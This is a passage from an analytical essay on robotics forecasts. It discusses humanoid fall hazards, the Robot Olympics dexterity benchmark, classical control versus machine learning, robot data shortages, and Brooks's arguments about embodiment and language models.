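| 0.9 metres | 9 kilograms | 0.45 metres | About 40 joules |
| 1.8 metres | 72 kilograms | 0.9 metres | About 635 joules |

Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions multiplies the energy of a fall by 16. Brooks gave a factor of eight, or somewhat more if the larger robot needs thicker legs, because he counted the extra mass but not the longer fall. If both robots toppled like rigid poles, the tall one's head would hit the floor at about 7.3 metres per second and the short one's at about 5.1. Engineers can reduce the energy by making the tall robot lighter than a scaled-up copy of the short one, but it would still fall from the same height.

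An emergency stop, the usual safety measure, can make a two-legged robot more dangerous. On a factory arm, it cuts the power and brakes hold the arm still. A wheeled robot stops moving. But a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. It could crouch before switching off, but that takes time and would not help if the battery or the computer had failed.

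The simplest solution is to keep people away from the robots, and someone apparently from Agility Robotics commented on Brooks's essay that fencing robots off from workers is normal in industry. The commenter called a 24-month plan for a humanoid that could safely leave its enclosure "a conservative timeline". Brooks, who once stood much too close to one of Agility's robots when it fell, advised the commenter not to expect one that soon.

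Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, prefers "centaur" robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (2026), he suggested that humanoid companies' general plan is to make the robots so valuable that society will tolerate the danger of falls, as it tolerates the danger of cars. That might work in a warehouse, but it is harder to imagine in a nursing home, where the people nearby are frail and could use a robot on wheels instead. This danger is a good reason to doubt forecasts about legs but has little bearing on forecasts about hands.

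### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 Holson also published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the best public test so far of whether robots need touch. It lists 15 household tasks in five events and offers medals to the first robots to do them. Holson thought robots could fold laundry because the task happens to suit their limitations. The people who teleoperated robots to train them had no sense of touch, could not feel forces at the wrist, could do little with the fingers except open and close them, and could place things only to within 1 to 3 centimetres. For the Games, he chose tasks that he expected to exceed these limits.

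A robot had to work autonomously, and its makers had to submit an uncut video at normal speed. Holson filmed himself doing every task, and a robot could take up to ten times as long as he did. The table shows who had won each medal by the time he announced a second round. PI stands for Physical Intelligence.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (PI) |
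| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (PI) | Turn a sock inside out (PI) | Hang a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and fasten a button (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (PI) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (PI) | Use a key (PI, with changed conditions) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog waste bag (PI) | Peel an orange without tools (unclaimed) |
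| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (PI) | Clean peanut butter off its own hand (PI) | Wash a greasy pan (PI) |

Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after the challenge, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics*. Its robots had simple two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. The company took a model it had already trained on many robot tasks and trained it further on each new task, using under nine hours of recordings for most.

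Physical Intelligence's robot completed ten tasks. Scientific American counted 11 by including the orange, which the gripper could not peel, so the company gave the robot a tool and did not count the result as a success. The company also made the key task easier by having the robot pick a key up off the table. In Holson's version, someone drops a keyring into the robot's hand, and the robot has to find the right key and use it without putting the keys down. Holson kept a medal open for a robot that takes the key in one hand and gets it into the lock without using the other. Some tasks used a robot fixed in place, although Holson had mobile robots in mind, but this probably made little difference to work at a table.

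The robot failed with the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. No amount of training would have solved that, and the company planned to change the gripper.

The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and got 72% of the way through the tasks. *The Robot Olympics Are Here* (Harvey, 2025) noted that opening the waste bag was awkward because the plastic could block the wrist cameras' view. Holson said that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make a policy fail. In his experience, each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data.

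But the company also gave the same extra training to a comparison model that had learned from images and text and had no earlier training on robots. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average. Earlier training on other physical tasks therefore raised the success rate from zero to about half, as the data explanation of Moravec's paradox would predict.

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. He said he had "wildly underestimated" robots with simple grippers and only vision. He had been sure that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors. After visiting the company, he learned that the robots could estimate force using a wrist camera, which shows how far the rubber fingers bend and how much the knife squashes the bread. If a rubber pad moves 1 millimetre for every newton of force, a camera that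 can detect a movement of a fifth of a millimetre can in effect measure a fifth of a newton.

Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away. His new view goes against the commercial interest of his company, which makes a different kind of robot, so his judgement deserves some weight. He still expects reliability and safety to take a long time.

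His second list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, is harder. Robots have to catch a thrown egg, fry an egg, separate a yolk using the shell, hammer in a nail and throw a yo-yo. They also have to clean up ketchup without leaving any residue, a task Holson added after readers complained that the first robots waved their sponges without cleaning much. Other tasks include putting a cover on a duvet, sorting a hand of cards while holding it, opening a granola bar, carrying a coffee table through a door with a person, and getting into a car. Several of these require speed or fingers that move independently, which the first list mostly did not.

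### What the results mean for Brooks's argument

The Robot Olympics weakened the conclusion of Brooks's argument more than its premises. His essay had cited Holson's list and singled out two of its tasks, hanging the dress shirt and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Within three months, a robot had cleaned off the peanut butter using the kind of hardware he considered inadequate. The shirt task remains undone, though as much because the gripper is too wide as because it lacks a sense of touch.

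His premise about front ends still holds, because the robots relied on images, which already had one. But his conclusion does not follow from it, because although robots lack a good way to process touch, for many tasks they can see its effects instead. His premise about human dexterity is also still true of people, but it turned out to be a poor guide to what a machine needs in order to spread peanut butter.

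Brooks has a better defence of his claim that robots were being trained on the wrong data. He was criticising companies that trained robots on video of human hands, whereas Physical Intelligence used recordings of people teleoperating its robots, with cameras close to the fingers. Pei describes a direct comparison in which a robot performed better when trained on 10,000 hours of recordings from gloves than on 2 million hours of web video. This supports Brooks's low opinion of ordinary video, but the gloves' advantage may come from recording finger positions more precisely rather than from recording touch. In another study, robots completed more of their tasks when trained on more hours of first-person human video, so such video is at least useful.

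The objection about touch is strongest for tasks in which a camera cannot see the object. None of Holson's 30 tasks requires a robot to find something by feel, as people do when they take keys out of a pocket. When Scientific American asked him how robots would do this, he said nobody knew yet, and that touch sensors were worse, more delicate and more expensive than cameras. A robot that could reliably pick the right object out of a closed bag without touch sensors would be much stronger evidence against Brooks's case than another robot that can make a sandwich.

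## Engineered control, machine learning and the charge that robotics lagged

The robots that won Holson's medals learned their skills from recordings. For most of the history of robotics, engineers relied on classical control instead. Some people think this history explains roboticists' pessimism. They argue that roboticists kept trusting hand-built models for years after deep learning had overtaken such models in speech and image recognition, so their long timelines reflect the limits of old tools.

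The charge that robotics lagged contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that roboticists adopted machine learning later than they could have, and the second is that this delay explains why they expect slow progress. If the second claim is true, roboticists who rely on learning should be much more optimistic than the rest.

### Picking up a mug with classical control

Classical control divides the job into steps:

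1. **Find the mug.** Software fits a three-dimensional model of the mug to the camera image and estimates six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation.
2. **Choose joint angles.** Geometry gives the hand's position *x* for any set of joint angles *q*, written *x* = *f*(*q*). The software solves this equation backwards to find angles that put the fingers on either side of the mug. Engineers call this inverse kinematics.
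3. **Plan a path.** A search program looks for a sequence of joint angles that gets the arm there without hitting anything.
4. **Follow the path.** Many times a second, a controller compares each joint with the plan and corrects the difference.

A common rule for the last step is the PD controller:

torque = *P* × (planned angle − actual angle) + *D* × (planned speed − actual speed)

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its planned angle, and the second like a damper that stops it from overshooting. Engineers choose the constants *P* and *D*. If *P* is 100 newton-metres per radian and the joint lags by 0.02 radians, or just over one degree, the first term adds 2 newton-metres of torque.

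Engineers can test and repair each step separately. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg counts this among the main strengths of such methods, along with people's ability to fully understand them and often guarantee that they work.

The trouble starts when the fingers touch the mug. Two fingers that hold a mug of mass *m* by friction must each press with a force of at least

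*N* = *mg* / 2*μ*

where *μ* measures how well the surfaces grip. For a 350-gram mug, that is 3.4 newtons if *μ* is 0.5, but 8.6 newtons if the mug is wet and *μ* falls to 0.2. A camera cannot measure *μ*. Small errors in position also become large forces. If a stiff arm pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of displacement, and the software places the counter 2 millimetres too low, the hand can press on it with 20 newtons.

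Contact also multiplies the number of cases. At each point where two surfaces might meet, they can stick, slide or separate, and each possibility has its own equations, so ten such points allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Posa's *Physical Learning for Robotics* calls modelling and predicting contact "the critical roadblock" for robots.

Engineers can avoid most of this for a known mug on a clear counter by using soft pads and a firm grip. A towel is much harder because it has no fixed shape. Six numbers cannot describe where it is, so the method fails at the first step.

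### Learning the same task

In imitation learning, a person teleoperates the robot through the task, perhaps 200 times, while a computer records the camera images, joint angles and commands. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains how this becomes a policy. The network receives the images and joint angles from one moment and predicts the next action. The training program then adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to what the person did. In the simplest version, it looks for the policy π that minimises

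Σ (π(*o*ₜ) − *a*ₜ)²

where *o*ₜ is what the sensors recorded at time *t* and *a*ₜ is the person's action.

Nobody has to write down the mug's shape or friction, but this simple formula can fail when operators do the task in different ways. If half of them reached around a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average of their movements goes straight into the bottle. Newer policies avoid this by learning to produce one of the typical movements instead of the average. The arm can also drift, because a small error puts it somewhere no operator put it, where the recordings give little guidance, so the next error is likely to be larger.

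In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward, such as a point for lifting the mug and a penalty for dropping it, and the robot learns by trial and error. Thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. Engineers vary the friction, weight and lighting between attempts, hoping that the range will include the conditions in the real kitchen. But they still have to program the physics of contact into the simulator, so this approach has the same problem that makes classical planners fail.

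A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction such as "pick up the blue mug" and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a network that has learned from the internet to connect pictures with words. That network can already recognise a mug, so robot data only has to teach it how to move.

Learning has not replaced every classical step. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most advanced models of this kind, and its output still goes through a simple PD controller. When the model specifies where the hand should go, inverse kinematics converts that into joint angles.

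### Sutton's bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

The charge against roboticists draws heavily on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He wrote that researchers repeatedly build in what they know about a problem, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that uses more computation overtakes theirs.

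Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. When a computer beat Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of moves, many chess researchers were dismayed, because they had spent years encoding how people understand the game. None of the examples involves robots, and all come from fields with plenty of data, so they are weak evidence about fields where data is scarce. Sutton also wrote about the long run and gave no dates.

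Brooks's *A Better Lesson* appeared six days later. He mainly objected that learning moves human effort elsewhere without removing it, since people still design the network and collect and label the examples. He called leaving out this work "sleight of hand". He also thought networks lacked useful built-in knowledge. One network classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake people avoid because they know stop signs are red.

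He also objected that networks needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful, and that only very large companies could afford to train them. Chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. He also argued that new chips built for neural networks would lock engineers into particular designs.

The objections about cost have proved to be poor forecasts. Brooks said such expensive training was "not a sustainable model" for progress, but companies paid for it and language models improved enormously. His point about human effort has held up better, particularly in robotics, where companies employ people to produce nearly every training example. Imitation learning also fits Sutton's lesson less well than it seems to, because he wanted machines that "can discover like we can", and a robot that copies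 teleoperators gets its skill from people.

### When learning reached robotics

Some roboticists used neural networks long before the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van by imitating a human driver. By 2016, four years after the breakthrough, roboticists were running large experiments. Google reported that year that up to 14 robot arms had made 800,000 attempts to grasp objects over two months, learning from their successes and failures.

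Robohub's *The future of robotics research* describes a 2019 debate on whether "the pervasiveness of deep learning in robotics research" stood in the way of scientific insight. The motion is some evidence of resistance to learning, but it also shows that deep learning was already common in the field.

OpenAI provides a useful test, because it had plenty of computing power and no attachment to classical control. In 2019 it showed a Shadow robotic hand manipulating a Rubik's cube. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the fingers after training entirely in simulation, on the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in two of ten attempts.

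OpenAI stopped this work in October 2020, which became public the following July. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said that AI made huge progress wherever data was plentiful and that a lack of data was holding robotics back. OpenAI believed in learning, but it gave up on robots for the reason that skeptical roboticists give. It has since returned to robotics, and an OpenAI entry appears on the leaderboard of RoboDojo-Sim, a test of robot policies, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

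Legged robots changed faster. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich recorded how the motors of a four-legged robot called ANYmal responded to commands, and trained a network to reproduce those responses in a simulator. They then trained the robot in the simulator, and it walked and ran in the real world. By 2021, thousands of simulated copies running on one graphics card could learn to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. Boston Dynamics had used classical control for its robots' famous backflips, and began adding reinforcement learning to the walking software of its commercial robot dog only around 2024.

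Machine learning took over sooner in walking than in manipulation, which suggests that lack of data delayed its adoption more than conservatism did. Simulators could supply practice for walking but not for manipulation. A conservative culture should have delayed both about equally, because the two fields share conferences and often laboratories.

Conservatism may still explain part of the delay. Simulators that could handle walking existed before 2012, so a lack of data cannot explain the seven years before ANYmal. Reinforcement learning was unreliable for much of that time, and simulation was slower. But a company whose robots already did backflips also had little reason to start again with a new method.

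### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg made the best-known estimate of how much data robots lack. He wrote in August 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot data came to about one year. At that rate of collection, he wrote, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

For the conversion, Goldberg cites Kevin Black, a researcher at Physical Intelligence, which is trying to close the gap. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A token is about three quarters of a word, so someone who reads 240 words a minute gets through 320 tokens a minute. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means

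15 trillion / 320 ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 89,000 years

of reading without a break.

The estimate rests on several assumptions, and most of them are doubtful.

**Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as today's largest models.** GPT-3, which could already do many language tasks in 2020, was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to Potter. Reading them at the same speed would take about 1,800 years.

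**Hours are a poor unit for comparing different kinds of data.** A robot that records 50 actions a second produces 180,000 in an hour, plus video, while a reader covers about 19,000 tokens. But successive robot actions are nearly identical, so most add little. OpenAI used 13,000 years of simulated experience, enough to fill an eighth of the gap between robot data and text, to train a robot hand to handle one cube.

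**Robots start from nothing.** Vision-language-action models start from networks that have already learned from much of the internet data in Goldberg's comparison.

The weakest assumption is that **data collection continues at the same rate**. In November 2025, less than three months after his editorial, the American company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

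| Rate of collection | Time to reach 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| One year of data per year | 100,000 years |
| 10,000 hours a week | About 1,700 years |
| One year of data in the first year, doubling annually | About 17 years |
| 10,000 robots recording without a break | 10 years |

The headline number is therefore useless as a forecast, but Goldberg uses it only to argue that companies need a better source of data than teleoperation. Potter agrees that teleoperation is hard to scale up, because each recording requires both a robot and a person. He adds that apparently only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

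### Simulation, video and working fleets

Goldberg considers three other sources. One of them, simulation, works well for robots that walk or fly, but he calls it "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. Tiny deformations and changes in friction determine whether a grip holds, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands. Goldberg doubts that software will recover precise finger movements from flat images in the foreseeable future. Training on first-person video has produced more encouraging results than he expected, though recordings from gloves seem to be far more useful per hour.

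He prefers to collect data from robots already in commercial use. Over four years, the parcel-sorting machines of his company, Ambi Robotics, recorded 22 years of data while handling more than 100 million parcels. Waymo has far more data. Its driverless cars had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, which is about 1,500 years of driving if they average 20 miles per hour.

These fleets show that commercial robots can collect data on the scale Goldberg has in mind. But Ambi's data is all about parcels, and general-purpose robots need varied data, which they cannot supply themselves until they are good enough to sell. Goldberg suggests moving from each skill to a neighbouring one, as Ambi did when it went from sorting parcels to stacking them. Getting from there to cooking might take a long time. He also has a financial interest in the approach he recommends.

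Lack of data is still a common complaint. In *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the founders of Dexory, which makes 60-foot warehouse robots, blame a shortage of data for physical AI lagging behind digital AI.

### What π0.7 can do

π0.7 is Physical Intelligence's answer to this shortage. It has about 5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Most belong to a vision-language model, and 860 million to a smaller network that turns that model's output into movements. It receives images from up to four cameras and plans 50 actions at a time, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots.

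The main innovation is how the company labels its data. Most earlier models learned from good demonstrations paired with a short description of the task. The researchers also trained π0.7 on failures, clumsy attempts and recordings of older policies. Each recording has labels for its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot works, the software sets these labels to quality 5 and no mistakes. A separate model can also generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, as a goal for π0.7.

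Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. In the most striking test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms and succeeded 80% of the time, although its training included no laundry data from those arms. Ten of the company's best teleoperators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the large arms, whereas people operating the smaller robots had often tilted the gripper.

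The air-fryer demonstration relied on human coaching. The robot failed when simply asked to cook a sweet potato because the task had too many stages, so a person had to coach it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second policy on the coach's instructions, and the robot did about as well when this policy replaced the coach. Teaching a task this way takes little effort, since nobody has to teleoperate the arms, but someone still has to know the steps and go through them with the robot.

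Ai and colleagues also admit that they cannot be sure which tasks were new to the model, because the training data is so large and varied that related skills may appear under another label or in the background of another task. They argue that generalisation consists of recombining old skills, and that users will not care about the difference. This argument is reasonable for tasks close to the training data, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on tasks that share little with that data.

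### Gemini Robotics and a harder test

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are also vision-language-action models, built on the company's Gemini language models. In the original 2025 version, a large network in a data centre interpreted the scene, and a small one on the robot turned the result into movements. In July 2026, Gemini Robotics 2 extended control to a humanoid's whole body, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It could also coordinate several robots, but its dexterity still lagged, according to *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). Version 2.5 followed on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as more dexterous, more reliable and safer.

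Reports differ on how well such models handle unfamiliar situations. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, an October article in MIT Technology Review described the most advanced systems, including Gemini Robotics, as highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data. That is hard to reconcile with π0.7's results of 60% to 80%. The reports probably differ because "unfamiliar" can mean anything from a new robot folding a familiar kind of shirt to a task unlike any in the training data.

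Results on shared tests are much lower than those the companies report on tasks they chose themselves. At the start of December 2026, the best model on RoboDojo-Sim succeeded 36% of the time, 环球网 reported. It came from the Chinese company Manifold AI and beat entries from Nvidia and OpenAI. As with Toyota's tests, the figure depends on how hard the organisers made the tasks.

### Does more data keep helping?

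Physical Intelligence tested this on laundry. Its researchers sorted their recordings by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and all of them, with and without quality labels. Models trained without the labels could get worse as lower-ranked recordings were added, while models trained with them kept improving. In another test, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

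These results support both Sutton and Brooks. The model improved with more data, as Sutton would expect, but only because people had marked the mistakes and graded the attempts, which is the kind of hidden labour Brooks described. The results also suggest that companies should seek variety in their data before volume, so the total hours collected are a poor measure of how close they are to succeeding.

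Generalist AI found that its models' errors in predicting the next movement fell along a smooth curve as the data grew, much as errors do for language models. But customers care about how often a robot fails at its tasks, and nobody can yet predict that from the curve. Suppose a robot fails at 30% of unfamiliar tasks, the middle of π0.7's range, and its makers want to reach 1%. If ten times as much data cuts failures tenfold, they need 30 times as much. If it only halves them, they need about 80,000 times as much. Collecting 30 times as much data would be expensive but possible, so they would need a better method only in the second case.

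### The case against relying on data

According to *Media Monitor*, Hurst, of Agility Robotics, thinks the premise that more data is the answer is fundamentally flawed. He also says that copying a person's shape is easy compared with copying how a person moves. One interpretation is that movement depends partly on the body's mechanics, such as springs in the legs, which more recordings cannot supply. Agility trains Digit's balance in simulation, so Hurst does not reject learning altogether. LeCun goes further and argues that the approaches that succeeded for language do not work for robots.

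MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a public debate among roboticists about this at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025. Leslie Kaelbling of MIT warned that without models of how the world works, engineers risk building systems "that work, until they suddenly don't". Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland said that real-world data is scarce and the variety of physical tasks is endless.

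Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, also of MIT, defended learning. Rus replied that the assumptions behind clean physical models fail outside controlled environments, and that no such model can capture folding laundry. Tedrake described a robot with simple grippers that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from errors in ways that engineers used to program by hand. This is a good response to Billard because it suggests that a robot doesn't need a separate example of everything that can go wrong, but it is less convincing as a response to Hurst, since slicing apples hardly tests the limits of a robot's body.

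Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for combining the two approaches. In his examples, robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a model that included some physics could predict. Posa wants to build the mathematics of contact into learning systems so that they need a fraction of today's data. Goldberg points out that Ambi already combines learned components with classical planning, and he has heard that Waymo does too.

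Sutton argues in his essay, against all of them, that built-in knowledge helps in the short term and gets in the way later. Goldberg accepts this, and believes that pure learning will eventually win and that general-purpose robots will become common. But he recommends hybrids for the next few years because they can start work now and collect the data. He therefore disagrees with Sutton's followers mostly about timing.

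Physical Intelligence's customers already work in a partly hybrid way, though for a different reason. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets other companies adapt Physical Intelligence's models. Customers collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on their robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one customer, Almond, had its robot smoothing the edges of spacers, small parts that go into the robot itself. With a general model, each new task thus takes much less work to teach, but people still have to teach it.

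### Are the roboticists who use learning more optimistic?

Some roboticists who use machine learning are optimistic. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, said in 2025 that his median estimate for robots that can run a household by themselves was 2030. But Tedrake, who made the case for data in Atlanta, said that solving robotics "may take decades", and Goldberg, who has spent years training networks to grasp objects, says only that he hopes to see general-purpose robots. Both work with machine learning, so reliance on older methods cannot explain their caution.

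Holson's case supports the charge better. He cut his minimum wait for home robots from 15 years to six after seeing what learned policies could do with simple grippers, so his earlier estimate reflected an outdated view of the methods. Six years is still longer than Huang or Musk expects.

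## Embodiment and roboticists' judgements of language models

Some roboticists expect slow progress for a more theoretical reason. They think intelligence requires embodiment, which means having a body whose forces and motions are part of how a system senses and acts. If they are right, AI that handles only text should eventually stop improving, however much text it learns from. Brooks made the best-known case for this view around 1990, and language models now provide a test of it.

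### Building a robot in layers

Brooks was reacting against robots that built a complete model of their surroundings before they moved. The most famous was Shakey, which researchers in California developed around 1970. It turned camera images into statements of formal logic, searched for a plan and then carried it out. Shakey worked only in rooms prepared with even lighting and dark baseboards that made the edges of the floor easy to find. Later robots of this type often took one to five minutes, or longer, for each cycle of sensing, modelling, planning and acting.

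Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed to do without the central model. He wrote that "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot should therefore keep sensing the world instead of consulting a description of it. He called his design the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers, each of which links sensing to action by itself. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three:

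1. **Avoid.** Allen measured distances with sonar. The bottom layer treated every echo as a push away from the object, added up the pushes and moved the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen if something was right in front of it.
2. **Wander.** About every ten seconds, this layer chose a random direction and added it to the pushes from obstacles.
3. **Explore.** This layer looked for a distant place to head towards and replaced the random direction with its own.

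The pushes weakened with the square of the distance. If *w* is the direction a higher layer wants, *dᵢ* is the distance to object *i* and *uᵢ* is an arrow of length 1 pointing towards it, Allen moved along

*w* − Σ *uᵢ* / *dᵢ*²

Suppose *w* has strength 1 and points straight at a wall, with distances in metres. When Allen is 2 metres away, the wall pushes back with a strength of 0.25, so Allen moves forward. At 1 metre the two cancel. If a person then steps in half a metre ahead of Allen, the person adds a push of 4 and Allen backs away, although the program has no concept of a wall or a person.

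A higher layer takes control by replacing the messages that a lower layer sends. In most of Brooks's robots in 1990, each replacement lasted less than a tenth of a second unless the higher layer renewed it, so the lower layer took over again if the higher one stopped. Brooks could therefore add new abilities without rewriting the old ones. But the top layer never had full control. Avoiding obstacles took Allen off course, so the explore layer had to measure the robot's actual movement and correct its course.

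Another robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from desks at MIT. The program that found a can steered Herbert towards it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started searching when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of infrared light between its fingers. As a result, Herbert could also take a can that a person handed to it. But Herbert was very unreliable, and there is no record of it fetching a can without a mistake.

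Critics took the title of Brooks's 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, literally. A later historical review with the same title quotes his reply that robots may have "partial models of the world". He rejected complete models and explicit statements of the robot's goals.

He also meant the layers to do much more than guide a robot around an office. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1985) lists eight layers, with exploring third. The five above it build maps, monitor changes, identify objects, plan changes to the world and, at the top, reason about how objects behave. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, doubted that anyone could reach the top layer this way. He agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no thought, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do.

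### Situated but not embodied

In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks defined two terms that people often confuse. A robot is **situated** if it deals with the "here" and "now" of its environment rather than with abstract descriptions, and the environment directly influences its behavior. It is **embodied** if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately affect what it senses. Brooks repeated the definitions in January 2026 with new examples. The table combines examples from both years.

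| System | Situated? | Embodied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No | It deals only with the numbers |
| Airline reservation system | Yes | No | It responds to thousands of requests a second, but only by exchanging messages |
| Spray-painting robot in a factory | No | Yes | It corrects for gravity but cannot perceive the object it is painting |
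| Robot face that converses with people | Yes | Not really | It responds to people but has no physical interaction with its surroundings |
| Carter, Robust.AI's warehouse cart | Yes | Yes | It avoids people, and a light push on its handle steers it however heavy its load |

A language model that answers a single mathematics question resembles the divisor program. A language-model agent that maintains a live website is more like the reservation system, because customers keep changing what the agent finds there and the result of each command affects what it does next. The agent receives only descriptions, such as the text of an error message, but so does a reservation system, which Brooks counted as situated. The agent also meets part of his definition of embodiment, since its actions immediately change what it reads. It still has no body and never has to deal with weight or friction, so it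 is situated but not embodied.

*Intelligence without Robots*, an early reply to Brooks, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for people who wanted to study complete agents in real environments. It proposed operating systems and databases as environments, partly because software experiments cost less and need less expertise. Today's coding agents work in such environments.

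### Three theses about bodies

Arguments about embodiment often move between three claims, which have different implications for language models.

**The origins thesis** is that intelligence arose from bodies. Brooks supported it with much the same evolutionary history that Moravec used. No firm prediction about language models follows from it, because engineers do not have to repeat evolution. At most, it suggests that human language should draw heavily on bodily experience, as when people speak of grasping an idea or say that prices are climbing.

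**The construction thesis** is that nobody can build an intelligent system without giving it a body. Brooks's 1990 version, the physical grounding hypothesis, holds that an intelligent system's representations must be "grounded in the physical world" through sensors and motors. He added that typed input and output were "no longer of interest", because they were not physically grounded. The thesis implies that a system that learns and communicates through text will not become intelligent.

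Brooks considered the objection that, because evolution moved quickly once symbols and language existed, AI researchers could perhaps skip the earlier stages and start with symbols. He answered that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That was a good reason to build robots his way, but it was weak evidence about machines that never have to move. He accepted that evidence should decide whether his hypothesis was right.

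**The skill thesis** is that physical skill requires learning through a body. On this view, a language model could explain how to tie a shoelace but would need physical practice before it could control a pair of hands well enough to tie one. The thesis implies nothing about how well a language model can do mathematics or programming.

### Brooks on language models

In his September 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks wrote that language models were more proficient with language than anyone had expected machines to be any time soon, although they had no direct experience of anything else. This was a large concession, because he had once dismissed typed input and output. Researchers had long assumed that a machine would have to solve the symbol grounding problem of how words come to refer to things before it could use language fluently. Alan Turing had similarly suggested in 1948 that a machine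 should "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, though he thought this was too hard with the technology of the time.

Brooks is less impressed by language models' accuracy. In January 2026 he wrote that a language model gives "something that sounds like an answer", because it has learned which word is likely to come next rather than facts. The first time he used ChatGPT, he was adapting a compiler, a program that translates code, to Apple's M1 chip. ChatGPT told him to call library functions with realistic names, but the linker, which joins pieces of compiled code, reported that the functions did not exist, and ChatGPT apologised when he asked for their documentation.

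In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), Brooks suggested that human language leads people to overestimate language models, much as a human shape leads them to overestimate humanoid robots. He thinks people confuse performance with competence. Someone who speaks fluently about a subject usually understands it, but a machine that does so may not. Brooks now considers the two biggest hypes of the moment to be humanoids and the idea that language models will replace masses of white-collar workers.

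His remedy is to surround the models with mechanisms that control what they say and do, which is the basis of his ten-year prediction about them. He thinks such mechanisms often help more than further training. His best example is coding assistants, which he says have made real progress in a narrow but important field.

Brooks's trouble with the compiler shows how much situatedness can help. ChatGPT had no access to the linker, so Brooks had to find the mistake himself. A coding agent that can run the linker gets the error message and can try something else. This resembles Brooks's 1990 advice to robot builders to keep checking the world instead of trusting an internal description of it.

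His point about predicting words is weaker. Developers begin training a language model by having it predict words, but this does not limit what the model can learn. To predict the next line of a correct proof, for instance, a model may have to work out the mathematics.

### Language models inside robots

Many other roboticists have put language models to work. Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence, for example, both build their vision-language-action models on them.

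A language model can also choose among skills that a robot already has. Suppose someone asks a robot to clean up spilled juice. The language model rates how useful each skill would be, and the robot's own software estimates the chance that the skill will work in the present situation. Multiplying the two numbers gives a score:

| Skill | Usefulness, from the language model | Chance of success, from the robot | Score |
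|---|---|---|---|
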